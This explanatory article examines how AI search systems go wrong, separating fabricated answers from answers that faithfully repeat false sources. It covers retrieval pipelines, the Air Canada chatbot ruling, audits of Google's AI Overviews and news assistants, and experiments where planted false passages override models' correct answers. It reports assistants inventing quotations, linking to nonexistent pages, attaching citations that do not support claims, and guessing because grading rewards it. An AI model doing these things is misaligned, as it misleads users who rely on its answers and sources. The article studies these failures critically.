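# Fabricated Answers and Wrong Sources: Two Ways AI Search Gets Things Wrong

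## How an AI search answer is made, and the two ways it can be wrong

An AI search system retrieves web pages and writes one answer from them, usually with links. Examples include ChatGPT's search mode, Perplexity and the AI Overviews at the top of Google's results. An older search engine returns a ranked list, and the reader opens the links, compares the pages and decides what to believe. An AI search system does most of that selecting before the reader sees anything.

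Such a system can go wrong in two ways. A fabricated answer contains a claim that the language model produced without support from any retrieved source, which is the usual sense of "hallucination". A retrieved-but-wrong answer accurately repeats a source that is false or misleading. Readers can rarely tell which error they are seeing, because both can appear in equally fluent prose with the same sort of link. But the errors arise in different parts of the system, and a fix for one may not reduce the other.

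### From question to answer

AI search uses a method called retrieval-augmented generation (RAG). The system fetches documents and adds them to the model's input, and the model generates an answer from them. In an invented example, a visitor to the island of Brenholm types "when does the last ferry leave Brenholm?" one afternoon in July. The correct answer that day is 21:30.

The system may not search at all. According to OpenAI's help page *Searching the web with ChatGPT*, ChatGPT may search automatically when a question would benefit from current information. Without a search, the whole answer comes from what the model learned in training.

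If the model does search, it usually rewrites the question first. In OpenAI's example, a researcher asks for the latest on cancer drugs that target CCR8, and ChatGPT searches for "CCR8 immunotherapy drug development 2025". After seeing the initial results, it may try a narrower query, such as "CHS-114 conference 2025". The query can also draw on the user's location and saved details, so a vegan in San Francisco who asks for nearby restaurants gets a search for vegan ones. Google (2026) calls this step "query fan-out" in a guide for website owners published in May. For a question about a lawn full of weeds, it lists "best herbicides for lawns" and "remove weeds without chemicals" among the searches its model might generate. *From Prompt to Recommendation* (2026), a study of how brands come to appear in AI answers, points out that the search query can therefore differ materially from what the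 user typed. The ferry question might become "Brenholm ferry timetable". If the rewrite drops the month, later steps may not restore it.

Next the system looks up the queries in a search index and collects candidate pages. It often cuts long pages into passages, because only part of a page may be relevant to the question. *SAGEO Arena* (2026), a research replica of a complete AI search engine, gathers candidates with a word-matching search that takes little computation. It scores the query separately against each passage and against structural information about the page, then merges the rankings with reciprocal rank fusion. In its usual form, this method gives each passage the sum of 1/(k + r) over all the rankings, where r is the passage's place in a ranking and k is a constant, commonly 60. With k at 60, a passage in first and third place scores 1/61 + 1/63, or about 0.0323, narrowly beating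 a passage in second and fourth place, which scores 1/62 + 1/64, or about 0.0318.

A reranker, a slower and more thorough scoring model, then reorders the leading passages. Only the top few are kept, because the language model's input has limited room. Ordinary computer code around the language model assembles that input from instructions, the question and the remaining passages. The textbook *Agentic Large Language Models* (van Duijn, van der Meer and colleagues, 2026) calls this code the "harness". The language model then writes its answer from the assembled input.

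Finally, the answer includes links. *What Drives AI Citations?* (2026) examined two 90-day collections of daily AI answers to commercial questions and found that ChatGPT cited only pages that its own search had retrieved, so the links in that study were not invented. But a link doesn't show how much the answer drew on the page. *From Public Posts to AI-Search Citations* (Liu, Hong and colleagues, 2026) points to research that separates retrieval, citation and actual use in the answer. A system may visit a page without citing it, or cite a page that contributed little to the text.

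### Relevance is not truth

Suppose the only hotel on Brenholm says on its website, "The last ferry leaves Brenholm at 20:00." The time is wrong, and the hotel benefits from the error because visitors who think they have missed the last ferry book a room. The ferry company's timetable is a grid of numbers without the words "last ferry". A relevance score measures how well a passage fits the question, so the hotel's sentence may well score higher than the timetable because it repeats the question almost word for word.

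AI search companies appear to consider reliability as well as relevance when they rank sources. Liu and colleagues describe the reranker as scoring documents for "relevance and credibility", and OpenAI describes its ranking factors as a means to "relevant, reliable information". Google also sets a higher bar for sources on what it calls "Your Money or Your Life" queries, where the quality of information is critically important (*AI Overviews and AI Mode in Search*, 2025). These measures can push an obscure or disreputable site down the list. But a site's general reliability is only indirect evidence about one sentence on it, and nothing in the pipeline as described checks the hotel's 20:00 against the boat's actual departure time.

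In a text introducing AI Overviews, Google describes them as built to show only information that is "backed up by top web results". Taken literally, this standard requires only that top results support the information, so a false page near the top would satisfy it.

### What the model brings of its own

An answer's content can come from the retrieved passages or from the large amount of knowledge the model stored during training, which readers cannot inspect. Tay (2025), in *When is a Hallucination Not a Hallucination?*, gives an example. A system is asked "Where is the Eiffel Tower?" and retrieves a passage that gives the tower's height and year of completion but not its location. The system correctly answers that the tower is in Paris, but it did not get that fact from the passage.

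The finished answer doesn't show which parts were retrieved and which came from the model's stored knowledge. Stanford HAI's *Generative Search Engines*, an account of an early study of four such engines, starts from the problem that there was no easy way to tell how much of a response the search results supported and how much was purely generative. This hardly matters for a well-known fact like the location of the Eiffel Tower, but it matters a great deal for obscure facts, because the model keeps producing plausible text when it has no stored knowledge to draw on.

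*Why Language Models Hallucinate* (Kalai, Nachum and colleagues, 2025) gives an example of a fabricated answer. The researchers asked an open-source model for Kalai's birthday and told it to answer only if it knew. In three attempts, the model gave 3 July, 15 June and 1 January. Kalai's birthday is in autumn.

They trace such errors to both stages of training. In pretraining, a model learns the statistical patterns of a huge body of text. Kalai and colleagues compare writing a valid statement with the easier task of sorting statements into valid and erroneous ones. Any language model can double as a sorter: a statement counts as valid if the model assigns it a probability above a certain threshold. From this they derive a lower bound, which in its simplest form reads:

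error rate ≥ 2 × (misclassification rate) − |V|/|E| − δ

Here |V| is the number of valid statements and |E| the number of plausible erroneous ones. The last term, δ, measures how far the model's probabilities differ from its training text, and ordinary pretraining tends to make it small. Because birthdays follow no pattern, the sorter can do little better than guess when a person's birthday never appeared in the training text, so its misclassification rate is close to one half. Doubling that gives almost one, and subtracting |V|/|E| changes little because each person has 364 wrong dates. A model that fits its training text well will therefore nearly always be wrong when it names such a date, even if every sentence in that text was true. A related result is that if 20% of the birthdays in the training text appear there exactly once, the model should get at least 20% of birthday facts wrong.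 Einstein's birthday appears many times, and models seldom get it wrong. Real training text also contains falsehoods, which models can learn and repeat.

Researchers disagree about whether this makes fabrication inevitable. *The System Hallucination Scale (SHS)* (2026) presents the statistical account alongside a stronger claim by Xu and colleagues, who proved that no language model can be free of hallucination on all inputs. Kalai and colleagues reply with a counterexample. A program that uses a fixed list of questions and answers plus a calculator, and returns "I don't know" to everything else, never hallucinates. Such a program has little practical use, but it shows that abstaining is always possible. It doesn't explain why trained models abstain so seldom.

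Kalai and colleagues attribute this to the way developers grade models. Most tests give one point for a correct answer and nothing for either a wrong answer or "I don't know", so a guess with a 10% chance of being right earns 0.1 points on average, more than abstaining does. Nine of the ten popular benchmarks they examined gave no credit for abstaining. The argument also applies to models that can search, because this kind of grading still favours a guess when the search finds nothing useful. The journal version, *Evaluating large language models for accuracy incentivizes hallucinations* (Kalai, Nachum and colleagues, 2026), gives the same explanation.

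### Faithful to the source, or true

Researchers working on automatic summaries encountered the difference between a supported claim and a true one before AI search existed. *Faithful to the Original* (2017) treated a summary's faithfulness to its source as a separate problem. *On Faithfulness and Factuality in Abstractive Summarization* (Maynez, Narayan and colleagues, 2020) then distinguished faithfulness from factuality. A summary is faithful if the input document supports everything in it, and factual if what it states is true.

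They also split unfaithful content by origin. An intrinsic hallucination garbles material from the document, and an extrinsic one adds material the document doesn't contain. One of their test articles was about Zac Goldsmith's selection as a candidate for mayor of London. One system's summary called Sadiq Khan, his likely rival, a "former London mayor", which is intrinsic. Another introduced a "Nigel Goldsmith", which is extrinsic. A third placed the election in 2016, which is also extrinsic because the article did not give the year, even though the year was right.

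For the main experiment, Maynez and colleagues took 500 BBC articles with summaries from four systems, and three annotators checked every summary. The best system produced faithful summaries for 26.9% of the articles. For another 7.8%, the summary was unfaithful but true. Over 90% of this system's hallucinations were wrong. These systems and their percentages are long obsolete, but the result for human writers is less dated. The researchers also checked the one-sentence summaries written by the BBC's own journalists, and 76.9% contained something that the article did not support. The journalists had drawn on what they knew. Unsupported content is normal in good human writing and is not by itself evidence of error.

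The annotators checked whether a summary was true only if it contained a hallucination. That was reasonable when every source was a BBC article, but it is not reasonable for AI search on the open web, where an evaluation built this way would count an answer that faithfully repeats a false source as a success.

Writers on this subject have never agreed on terms. Dreyer, Liu and colleagues (2021), in *Evaluating the Tradeoff Between Abstractiveness and Factuality in Abstractive Summarization*, used "factuality" to mean agreement with the input document, which Maynez and colleagues call faithfulness. OpenAI's *Why language models hallucinate* defines hallucinations as "plausible but false statements", whether or not a source contains them. *When Should LLMs Abstain?* (2026) counts content that is either unsupported or factually incorrect, and Furze's explainer for general readers, *What are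 AI hallucinations?*, uses a similarly broad definition. A model that copies the hotel's 20:00 has hallucinated by OpenAI's definition but not by that of Maynez and colleagues, so a published "hallucination rate" means little unless the reader knows which definition was used.

Even the narrower word "supported" is imprecise. Maynez and colleagues count anything a reader can infer from the document, but readers and systems infer different amounts. Tay gave NotebookLM, a Google tool that answers from documents the user supplies, the information that Lee Kuan Yew was prime minister of Singapore from 1 January 1959, then asked whether Lee was born after 2 January 1959. The answer has to be no, but NotebookLM failed to give it, while OpenAI's GPT-4o did. In another test, most of the tools inferred too much. From an abstract about gender-related concepts in the text of papers, they concluded that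 a search method favoured papers with male authors.

### Four kinds of answer, and one that does not fit

Support and correctness are separate questions, so they combine in four ways. The ferry question can produce all of them.

| | Correct | Incorrect |
|---|---|---|
| **Supported** | "21:30", taken from the ferry company's timetable | "20:00", taken accurately from the hotel's page (retrieved-but-wrong) |
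| **Unsupported** | "21:30", although the retrieved pages describe the island and give no times (fabricated, but right through stored knowledge or luck) | "22:15", a time on none of the retrieved pages (fabricated and wrong) |

A claim can be true and still be fabricated, because "fabricated" here describes where the claim came from. The unsupported 21:30 happens to be correct, so it doesn't harm the visitor, but the same process could as easily have produced 22:15.

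Checking the source gives a reader reason to doubt only one of the two incorrect answers. A visitor who opens the link behind "22:15" finds no such time, but one who opens the link behind "20:00" finds that time on the hotel's page and becomes more confident in it. Tay reports a real case in which a user of Undermind, a research search tool, found that it had selected a paper as relevant based on an abstract that made false statements. The user could discover this only by looking beyond the abstract. A false page may also lead the model to give a wrong answer when it would have answered correctly without the page. Researchers have begun to count how often real systems produce each of the four kinds of answer, notably for Google's AI Overviews.

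Now suppose that the timetable has two grids. The last ferry leaves at 21:30 from May to September and at 18:10 for the rest of the year. A second visitor, planning a trip in November, asks the same question and receives "21:30" with a link to the timetable. The ferry company published that time, and it is correct for May to September, but a visitor who relies on it in November will miss the last ferry. This can easily happen with passage-level retrieval, because a passage cut from the middle of the page can include the times but leave out the heading with the months.

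An answer like this is conditionally correct, meaning that it is true for some people, places, dates or versions but misleading without that condition. Its place in the table depends on who is asking, which can't be determined from the answer or the source. Kalai and colleagues acknowledge the same gap in their theory. In their example, a user asks about phones, meaning land lines, and gets an answer about cellphones. Their definition doesn't count this as an error because it considers only the prompt and the response.

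### Air Canada's chatbot

Classifying a real error is harder than classifying a hypothetical one, because evidence of how the answer was produced is often missing. One example is *Moffatt v. Air Canada* (2024), a small-claims decision by British Columbia's Civil Resolution Tribunal. Jake Moffatt's grandmother died in November 2022, and Moffatt went to Air Canada's website to book a flight to Toronto. A chatbot there replied that customers who had already travelled could still apply for the reduced bereavement fare within 90 days of the ticket's issue. The words "bereavement fares" in the reply linked to an Air Canada page where the policy excluded requests made after travel. Moffatt relied on the chatbot, paid full fare in both directions, applied for the reduced fare within a week and did not get the refund.

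Air Canada argued that it could not be liable for information from its chatbot. Christopher Rivers, the tribunal member who heard the case, called this "a remarkable submission" and held the company responsible for everything on its website, whether it came from a static page or a chatbot. Rivers also did not accept that Moffatt should have followed the link, because a customer has no reason to know that one part of a company's site is accurate and another is not. Air Canada had to pay $650.88 in damages, plus interest and fees.

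Judged against the linked page, the chatbot's reply was unsupported and incorrect. The decision does not establish that a language model fabricated it, although the law firm Manatt used the word "fabricated" in the headline of *AI Gone Wild*. Air Canada gave the tribunal no information about the nature of its chatbot, and Rivers described it only as an automated system that responds to a person's prompts. A language model may have generated the 90-day rule, an employee may have written it into a script, or the chatbot may have repeated some other company document that was out of date, which would make the reply retrieved-but-wrong. An Air Canada representative admitted to "misleading words" and told Moffatt that the company had noted the issue so that it could update the chatbot, which is compatible with all three explanations. A record of the text the chatbot used to build its reply might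 have shown which explanation was right, but the tribunal did not need one to decide who should pay.

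## Google's AI Overviews: counting wrong answers and unsupported answers separately

Google's AI Overviews provide more evidence to check than Air Canada's chatbot did. Each one includes links, most of them to a particular passage on a page, so an outsider can check whether the answer is right and whether the linked passages support it. Oumi, a start-up that makes tools for building AI models, checked both at the request of The New York Times and published its results in April 2026. Webb (2026) describes the method in *Oumi's Study Finds 50% of AI Overviews Untrustworthy*.

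The questions came from SimpleQA, a set of just over 4,000 short factual questions with known answers, which OpenAI built to test language models. Oumi's software entered each question into Google through an automated browser, took a screenshot of the AI Overview if one appeared, and recorded its links. It then converted the screenshot to text and downloaded the passages behind the links.

Two language models judged the overviews. GPT-5 (which Webb calls GPT-4 in one place) checked only whether each overview's answer to the question matched SimpleQA's. HallOumi++, a model that Oumi built to detect unsupported claims, compared every claim in the overview with the cited passages. An overview can answer the question correctly and still contain a false statement. Search Engine Land's *Google AI Overviews* mentions one that gave the right age at death for the baseball player Dick Drago but the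 wrong date of death. If the question was about Drago's age, that overview counts as correct.

### Results by overview and by claim

Oumi could assess 1,609 overviews from its February 2026 round, when Google's Gemini 3 model was writing them. About 9% gave a wrong answer. Another 39% gave the correct answer and made only claims that the cited passages supported. The remaining 52% gave the correct answer but included at least one unsupported claim.

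That 52% may include overviews in which only a side detail was unsupported, so it is not the share whose answer was fabricated. The test is also strict, because one unsupported claim was enough to fail an overview, and overviews contained three claims on average. In overviews with a correct answer, about 68% of claims had support. At that rate, only about a third of three-claim overviews would pass if each claim passed or failed independently. The actual share of correct overviews that passed was 43%.

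Oumi also counted the 4,876 claims individually. The table gives each group as a share of all of them.

| | Supported by the cited passages | Not supported |
|---|---|---|
| **Claims in overviews with a correct answer** | 63% | 29% |
| **Claims in overviews with an incorrect answer** | 4% | 4% |

About half the claims in the wrong overviews lacked support, compared with just under a third in the correct ones. Missing support is therefore a weak warning sign. Wrong overviews were so rare that an unsupported claim was still about seven times as likely to come from an overview with the correct answer as from a wrong one.

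The supported claims in a wrong overview may be true, so the bottom row doesn't show an even split between retrieved-but-wrong and fabricated answers, the two incorrect cells of the two-by-two table. Suppose an overview names the company that runs the Brenholm ferry, gives the length of the crossing and says that the last boat leaves at 22:15. The first two claims are true and come from the company's website, but the third isn't on any page. This overview adds two supported claims to the bottom row even though no source was wrong. If the third claim were instead the hotel's false "20:00", the overview would add three supported claims, one of them false.

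The totals do not show which pattern is more common. The wrong overviews, about 137 in all, contain roughly 195 supported claims, so it is possible that every wrong overview repeated a false source, or that none did. Retrieved-but-wrong answers could therefore make up anywhere from zero to 9% of the overviews. Narrowing that range would require checking the claim that gives the answer in each wrong overview against its sources. Webb does not report how many of those claims were supported.

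Individual cases show that both kinds of failure occur. The Times article, which also ran as Miami Herald's *How accurate are Google's AI overviews?*, describes an overview that said Bob Marley's home became a museum in 1987. The museum opened on 11 May 1986. Of the three linked pages, a Facebook post gave no opening date, a travel blog was inexact, and a Wikipedia page gave both 1986 and 1987. In another case, the overview stated that there was no record of the cellist Yo-Yo Ma's induction into the Classical Music Hall of Fame, although it linked to the Hall of Fame's own website, which lists him among its inductees.

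### More correct answers, less support

Oumi had run the same searches in October 2025, when Gemini 2 answered the most complex questions. Only 158 questions had usable overviews and citations in both rounds. On these, wrong answers fell from 11% to 6%, but correct and fully supported overviews also fell, from 52% to 38%. Correct overviews with an unsupported claim rose from 37% to 56%. The Miami Herald article gives the 37% and 56% as shares of the correct answers, but in Webb's breakdown they are shares of all 158 overviews, which would make the shares of correct answers about 42% and 60%.

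Wrong answers fell by about eight overviews, few enough that chance could explain the drop. The fall in full support, about 22 overviews, is harder to attribute to chance. However, the larger rounds back up the rise in accuracy from 85% to 91%.

Webb suggests that newer models that reason at length before answering may hallucinate more, but Oumi did not test this. Another possible explanation is that the newer model can answer more questions from memory. Google DeepMind (2025) reported that Gemini 3 Pro scored 72.1% on a test of stored knowledge, up from 54.5% for Gemini 2.5 Pro. A model with more stored knowledge will be right more often, and it may also add more details that the linked passages do not contain.

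### How a link gets attached to an answer that did not come from it

Readers tend to assume that a model found a fact on a page, wrote it down and then linked to the page. In *How Do LLMs Cite?*, van Dort and Heuss (2026) tested whether models really cite this way. They call a citation correct if the source backs the claim, and faithful if the model used the source to produce the claim. ("Faithful" has a different meaning when applied to summaries.) If a model answers from stored knowledge, as in the Eiffel Tower example, and then cites a document that happens to agree, the citation is correct but not faithful.

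To see how a model decides when to cite, they examined the inside of Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct, a small open model from Meta. They asked it short factual questions twice, once with a document that contained the answer and once with an irrelevant document of similar form. The instructions told the model to cite the document only for information that came from it. The researchers then copied internal values from one run into the other, a technique called activation patching, and measured the effect on the model's next step after the answer. At that point it could either open a citation or end the sentence. For each patch they computed:

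score = (patched − corrupted) / (clean − corrupted)

Each term measures how strongly the model prefers opening a citation to ending the sentence. "Clean" is the run with the relevant document, "corrupted" is the run with the irrelevant one, and "patched" is the corrupted run after the researchers inserted a value from the clean run. A score of 1 means the patch fully restored the citation, and 0 means it had no effect.

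In one example, the model is asked for the capital of Uganda and given a document that reads "Kampala is the capital of Uganda". Early in its processing, the model appears to mark "Uganda" in the question as something the document also mentions. The question is identical in both runs, yet changing the model's internal representation of "Uganda" in the question was enough to restore or break the citation. Its representation of the answer, "Kampala", was not among the strongest influences. Van Dort and Heuss conclude that the decision to cite relies heavily on shallow matching of names, and that it can run in parallel with the process that produces the answer.

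If Google's system worked this way, it would treat a Facebook post about the Bob Marley Museum as worth citing for a question about the year the museum opened, even though the post doesn't give the year. But Llama-3.1-8B is far smaller than the models behind commercial AI search, and Google may attach its links by another method. The experiment shows one way an answer can end up with a citation that doesn't support it, but not how often this happens in AI Overviews.

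Some of the fully supported overviews in Oumi's 39% may have come from the model's memory, with links that happened to agree, so the figure doesn't measure how many were based on the linked pages. This does little harm while the model's memory is right, because a reader who checks the link will still find the right information.

### Google's objections and the study's own limits

Google said the study had "serious holes". Its spokesperson, Ned Adriance, objected that SimpleQA contains wrong answers and "doesn't reflect what people are actually searching on Google". According to Webb, the company prefers its own dataset. *SimpleQA Verified* (2025) presents that dataset as a cleaner selection of 1,000 questions from the original. Webb replies that Gemini models' scores on the two datasets are within about 3% of each other. He leaves readers to decide whether a test of a Google product should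 have to use Google's questions.

The first objection can account for only part of the result. OpenAI's *Introducing SimpleQA* estimates that about 3% of the dataset is faulty. OpenAI had a third person answer 1,000 of the questions, and that person disagreed with the official answer 5.6% of the time. Half of those disagreements came from real problems with the question, such as ambiguity or conflicting websites. Even if every faulty question had counted against Google, they would explain only about a third of the wrong answers. Faulty questions would explain none of the unsupported claims, because HallOumi++ compared the overviews with the linked passages and did not use SimpleQA's answers.

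Google's second objection is stronger. The Decoder's *Google's AI Overviews are correct nine out of ten times, study finds* points out that SimpleQA contains only questions that at least one AI model had already failed. Overviews are therefore probably more accurate on everyday searches. The Times nevertheless applied the error rate to Google's 5 trillion searches a year and estimated tens of millions of wrong answers an hour. That estimate assumes that every search produces an overview and that ordinary searches are as hard as SimpleQA questions, and both assumptions are doubtful. The Decoder also notes that Oumi did not test whether people would have found better answers through ordinary search results.

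Oumi ran 4,326 searches per round but reports whether sources supported the overview for only 1,609 of them, or 37%. Some searches may have produced no overview. Oumi also included only overviews whose links all pointed to specific passages whose text it could find. This rule makes sense because a judge can't compare a claim with a missing passage, but it removes some of the overviews that readers would have the most trouble checking. The true rate of unverifiable claims could therefore be higher.

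Another of Oumi's choices could have made the claims look less well supported than they were. Webb assumed that Gemini was given the linked passages and the titles and addresses of their pages, but acknowledges that it may also have used other parts of those pages, or pages that the overview did not cite. A claim drawn from either would count as unsupported even though the model had not made it up. Webb calls a third of the claims "hallucinated", which goes further than the measurement allows. It is safer to conclude that the passages Google offered as evidence did not back them.

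The judges could also make mistakes. Oumi checked some of their decisions by hand, and Webb reports one result, from 25 overviews with correct answers. HallOumi made no false positive judgements on these and about 3% false negatives. This is reassuring about the large top row of the table, but the reported check does not cover wrong overviews. Webb also gives no error rate for the model that judged correctness.

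Oumi also had a commercial interest in the results, because a high rate of unsupported claims helps advertise a tool that detects them. Webb's article promotes the company's platform for building models like HallOumi and offers free credits to new users. The company had not released HallOumi++ when it published the results, so outsiders could not use it to repeat the support check.

### Journalists as judges

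In October 2025, the BBC and the European Broadcasting Union (EBU), an alliance of public broadcasters, published a larger study with human judges, *News Integrity in AI Assistants* (2025). Between 24 May and 10 June 2025, 22 broadcasters in 18 countries put 30 news questions to the free versions of ChatGPT, Copilot, Gemini and Perplexity. The questions came from real audience searches, such as "Who is the Pope?" and "How did Trump calculate the tariffs?", and the organisers did not choose them for difficulty. The judges were 271 journalists, who rated 2,709 answers without knowing which assistant had written them.

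The EBU and BBC found at least one significant issue in 45% of the answers. Sourcing was the most common problem, affecting 31% of answers, followed by accuracy at 20%. Like Oumi, they asked about accuracy and support separately, and their counts for each assistant show why this is worthwhile.

| | Significant accuracy issues | Significant sourcing issues |
|---|---|---|
| **ChatGPT** | 20% | 24% |
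| **Copilot** | 18% | 15% |
| **Perplexity** | 16% | 15% |
| **Gemini** | 14% | 72% |

The accuracy column leaves out a separate rating for direct quotations, which the overall 20% includes. Gemini had the fewest significant accuracy issues but by far the most sourcing issues. Ranking the four assistants on accuracy alone would have put Gemini first, even though its answers were the hardest to verify.

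However, Gemini's 72% measures something different from Oumi's unsupported claims. Gemini gave no link to a specific page in 42% of its answers, and Oumi's selection rule would have excluded those answers. In 54%, it made sourcing claims that were wrong or impossible to verify, such as "according to CBC News" in an answer with no link to CBC. The test may have encouraged such claims, because every prompt asked the assistant to use the broadcaster's own material where possible. The organisers considered including AI Overviews but left them out because Google often showed none for current news questions.

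The journalists who judged the answers had a stake in this study as well. They worked for the broadcasters whose material the assistants were using, and the EBU and BBC report calls for publishers to have more control over that use. But they knew the subjects well, and each broadcaster's project team checked that clear evidence supported every significant issue. Some said checking a single answer could take several hours, far longer than an ordinary reader would spend.

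The assistants have changed a great deal since mid-2025, and they were already improving then. The share of answers with a significant issue fell from 51% in the BBC's first round, which used answers from December 2024, to 37% in its part of this one. The EBU said in its press release, *Largest study of its kind shows AI assistants misrepresent news content* (2025), that it was looking for ways to continue the research on a rolling basis, but no later round seems to have appeared. Advanced Television's *EBU calls for AI governance frameworks that protect public service media* (2026), a news report from July, still relied on the October 2025 figures.

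The journalists' examples include both fabricated answers and wrong answers taken from real pages, though the EBU and BBC did not count the two separately. When asked about a strike by refuse collectors in Birmingham, Perplexity gave two quotations that were not in the cited articles or anywhere else the evaluators looked. Gemini, Copilot and ChatGPT each linked to some pages that did not exist. In other cases, the assistant accurately repeated a real page that was a poor basis for the answer. Perplexity presented a satirical column about Tesla owners as fact. When the BBC asked whether to worry about bird flu, Copilot replied that a vaccine trial was under way in Oxford, citing a BBC article from 2006.

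## One altered sentence: when a model gives up a right answer for a wrong document

The journalists who judged Copilot's answer about bird flu could not see what it would have written without the 2006 article. The best-known failures of AI search leave the same uncertainty. In May 2024, Google's AI Overviews advised users to add glue to pizza sauce and to eat one rock a day. In *Don't Pick a Winner*, Pham Van and Tran (2026) point out that both answers accurately repeated retrieved pages, one a forum joke and the other a satirical article, and that the language model already had better information. That is plausible, but the answers alone can't prove it.

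Researchers can ask a model the same question with and without a document and compare the answers. They use the term "knowledge conflict" for a disagreement between what a model stored in training and what it reads in a document. The most useful conflicts for this experiment are those where the stored answer is right and the document is wrong.

### Counting the right answers that a document replaces

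In *RAG-Stress*, published in October, Zhou, Chen and colleagues (2026) create such cases on purpose. They first ask a model a question without any documents and keep the question only if the model answers it correctly. They then take a passage that supports the right answer and change the one statement that contains it, so that the passage supports a false answer of the same type. In their made-up example, an institute founded in Northbridge is instead founded in Southbridge, and the rest of the passage is unchanged. The model then reads the altered passage and answers the question again.

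Their main measure is the misleading rate, the share of a model's right answers that it gives up for the planted false one:

misleading rate = F / K

Here K is the number of questions the model answered correctly without documents, and F is the number of those for which it gives the planted answer instead of the right one after reading the altered passage. If a model gets 800 questions right by itself and then adopts the false answer to 160 of them, its misleading rate is 20%. Questions the model could never answer don't affect the rate, though they would lower an ordinary accuracy score. The rate also excludes answers that are wrong in some other way, so it measures only how often the model adopts the false claim.

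Each model read the passages under two instructions. The strict one told the model to treat the documents as "the primary source of truth", even if they appeared mistaken. The lenient one told it to "prefer your own knowledge if the documents conflict with well-known facts".

In one saved example, Llama-3-8B, a small open model, correctly answered a question with "Tomb Raider" when it had no documents. It gave the same answer under both instructions when it read the original passage. Zhou and colleagues then altered the passage to support "Uncharted", another adventure game series. The model still answered "Tomb Raider" under the lenient instruction, but answered "Uncharted" under the strict one. The researchers picked this example after seeing the results, so it illustrates the effect but doesn't show how common it is.

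### Results for fifteen systems

The table shows how often the altered statement misled models on TriviaQA, a large collection of trivia questions with supporting documents. The rates are given as ranges because Zhou and colleagues placed the statement at the beginning, middle or end of the passage. On average, models adopted it most often when it came at the end.

| | Strict: trust the documents | Lenient: may prefer own knowledge |
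|---|---|---|
| **GPT-5.6** | 20–21% | 8–9% |
| **Claude Opus 4.6** | 13–19% | 3–8% |
| **Average of seven API models** | 20–25% | 8–13% |
| **Average of four small open models** | 34–42% | 23–28% |
| **Average of four search agents** | 44–52% | 36–40% |

The API models are large models, including GPT-5.6 and Claude Opus 4.6, that the researchers used through the providers' programming interfaces. Under the strict instruction, these models gave up between a fifth and a quarter of their right answers because of one altered statement. The lenient instruction cut that share by more than half.

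The search agents had much higher misleading rates. Their developers had trained them to search and answer by reinforcement learning, a method that rewards a model for successful attempts. Allowing them to rely on their own knowledge reduced that rate by only about a fifth. This may be because the training rewarded them for using whatever a search returned, in a setting where the results were usually right. But the agents also differ from the other systems in other ways, and Zhou and colleagues caution that the comparison doesn't isolate the effect of training.

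Every system read fixed passages with live search turned off. The agents therefore could not work as designed, including by searching again when something looked doubtful. The test shows what a model does once it has a false passage, but not how often a search would return one.

Zhou and colleagues report no margins of error for these rates, and each model was tested on a different set of questions, those it had answered correctly at the start, so modest differences between two models mean little. The evidence for a difference between the two instructions is much stronger. Every system adopted the false answer more often under the strict instruction, on TriviaQA and on two other question sets, and the gap persisted when the researchers reworded the instructions for two models. It also appeared on medical exam questions. On those from the US licensing exam, GPT-5.6's misleading rate was 21%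 under the strict instruction and 10% under the lenient one. Human annotators checked 1,000 of the altered passages and found 88% of them sound. Counting only the sound ones made the gap slightly larger.

### Which false claims a model accepts

*ClashEval* (Wu, Wu and Zou, 2024) had reported a similar test two years earlier, with more than 1,200 questions about drug doses, sports records, news, dates, names and places. GPT-4o adopted the document's answer 61% of the time when its own answer was right and the document was wrong. Claude Opus, the most resistant of the six models tested, did so 31% of the time.

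Their main addition was to vary how wrong the document was. They multiplied some numbers by factors from 0.1 to 10, shifted years by up to a century, and replaced names with slightly different or absurd ones, such as "Blob Lawnface" for Bob Green. The further a value was from the truth, the less often models adopted it.

For example, when asked for the maximum daily dose of the drug olanzapine for agitation, GPT-4o answered 20 mg without a document. The reference answer was 30 mg, and the model gave that answer when it had the correct passage. When the dose in the passage was changed to 45 mg, the model answered 45 mg, but when it was changed to 300 mg, the model went back to 20 mg. It repeated the moderate error but not the absurd one, and readers are also less likely to notice a moderate error.

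The model also switched to the document's answer less often when it was more confident in its own. Wu and colleagues measured confidence as the probability that the model assigned to the words of its answer when it had no document. The effect varied by subject. Where it was strongest, each rise of 10 percentage points in confidence lowered the chance of following the document by 4.5 points.

GPT-4o's 61% and GPT-5.6's 20% come from tests that differ too much to show that newer models have largely overcome the problem. *ClashEval* asked about obscure facts, such as the year of a census in an Iranian village, on which a model is likely to be less confident than on popular trivia. Another test found that recent models are still easy to mislead. *Three Regimes of Context-Parametric Conflict* (Jeripity Venkata, 2026) put a single false sentence in front of each of 450 questions, most of them about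 films, books and other creative works. With no instruction about what to trust, GPT-5.5, Claude Sonnet 4.6 and Gemini 2.5 Flash each repeated the false sentence at least 97% of the time. The models could not have answered many of these questions anyway, but the rate was nearly as high for the best-known third of the subjects.

Instructions made an even larger difference here than in *RAG-Stress*. On 100 of the questions, all three models repeated the false sentence every time they were told to use only the document. When told to use their own knowledge because the document might contain errors, they repeated it 6% to 12% of the time. The study is small and by a single researcher, but its result agrees with that of Zhou and colleagues and suggests that whether these models follow a document depends largely on their instructions.

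### The cost of ignoring documents

Although a change of policy has so much effect, developers have good reasons not to tell every model to rely on its own knowledge. Telling a model to keep to the documents is a common defence against fabrication, because it discourages the model from filling gaps with plausible text. Suppose a search about the Brenholm ferry returns only general descriptions of the island. A model that keeps to those pages will not make up a departure at 22:15. But if the hotel's page is among the results, the same instruction makes the model more likely to repeat the hotel's false time of 20:00.

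A model that ignored documents would also lose the benefit of searching. In *ClashEval*, GPT-4o answered 9% of the news questions correctly without a document and 97% with a correct one. Across all subjects, a correct document raised its accuracy from 47% to 94%. To report yesterday's election result, or correct a fact it learned wrongly, a model must sometimes use what a document says instead of what it has stored.

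Zhou and colleagues examined both sides of this trade-off in a separate audit of 500 questions with two small open models, Llama-3-8B and Qwen3-8B. The harmful override rate is the same measure as the misleading rate, which is how often a model replaced a right answer after reading an altered passage. The beneficial correction rate is the share of initially wrong answers that the model corrected after reading an unaltered passage.

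| | Harmful override: lenient | Harmful override: strict | Beneficial correction: lenient | Beneficial correction: strict |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| **Llama-3-8B** | 50.5% | 64.5% | 72.4% | 70.4% |
| **Qwen3-8B** | 54.2% | 63.8% | 72.9% | 73.0% |

The strict instruction increased harmful override by 14.0 points for Llama and 9.7 for Qwen, and neither increase is likely to be due to chance. It produced no detectable gain in correction, and the 95% confidence intervals allow for a gain of at most 1.0 point for Llama and 1.8 for Qwen. The wording of the lenient instruction may explain this, since it tells a model to depart from the documents only where they contradict well-known facts. The model can still follow the passage on a question it can't answer on its own.

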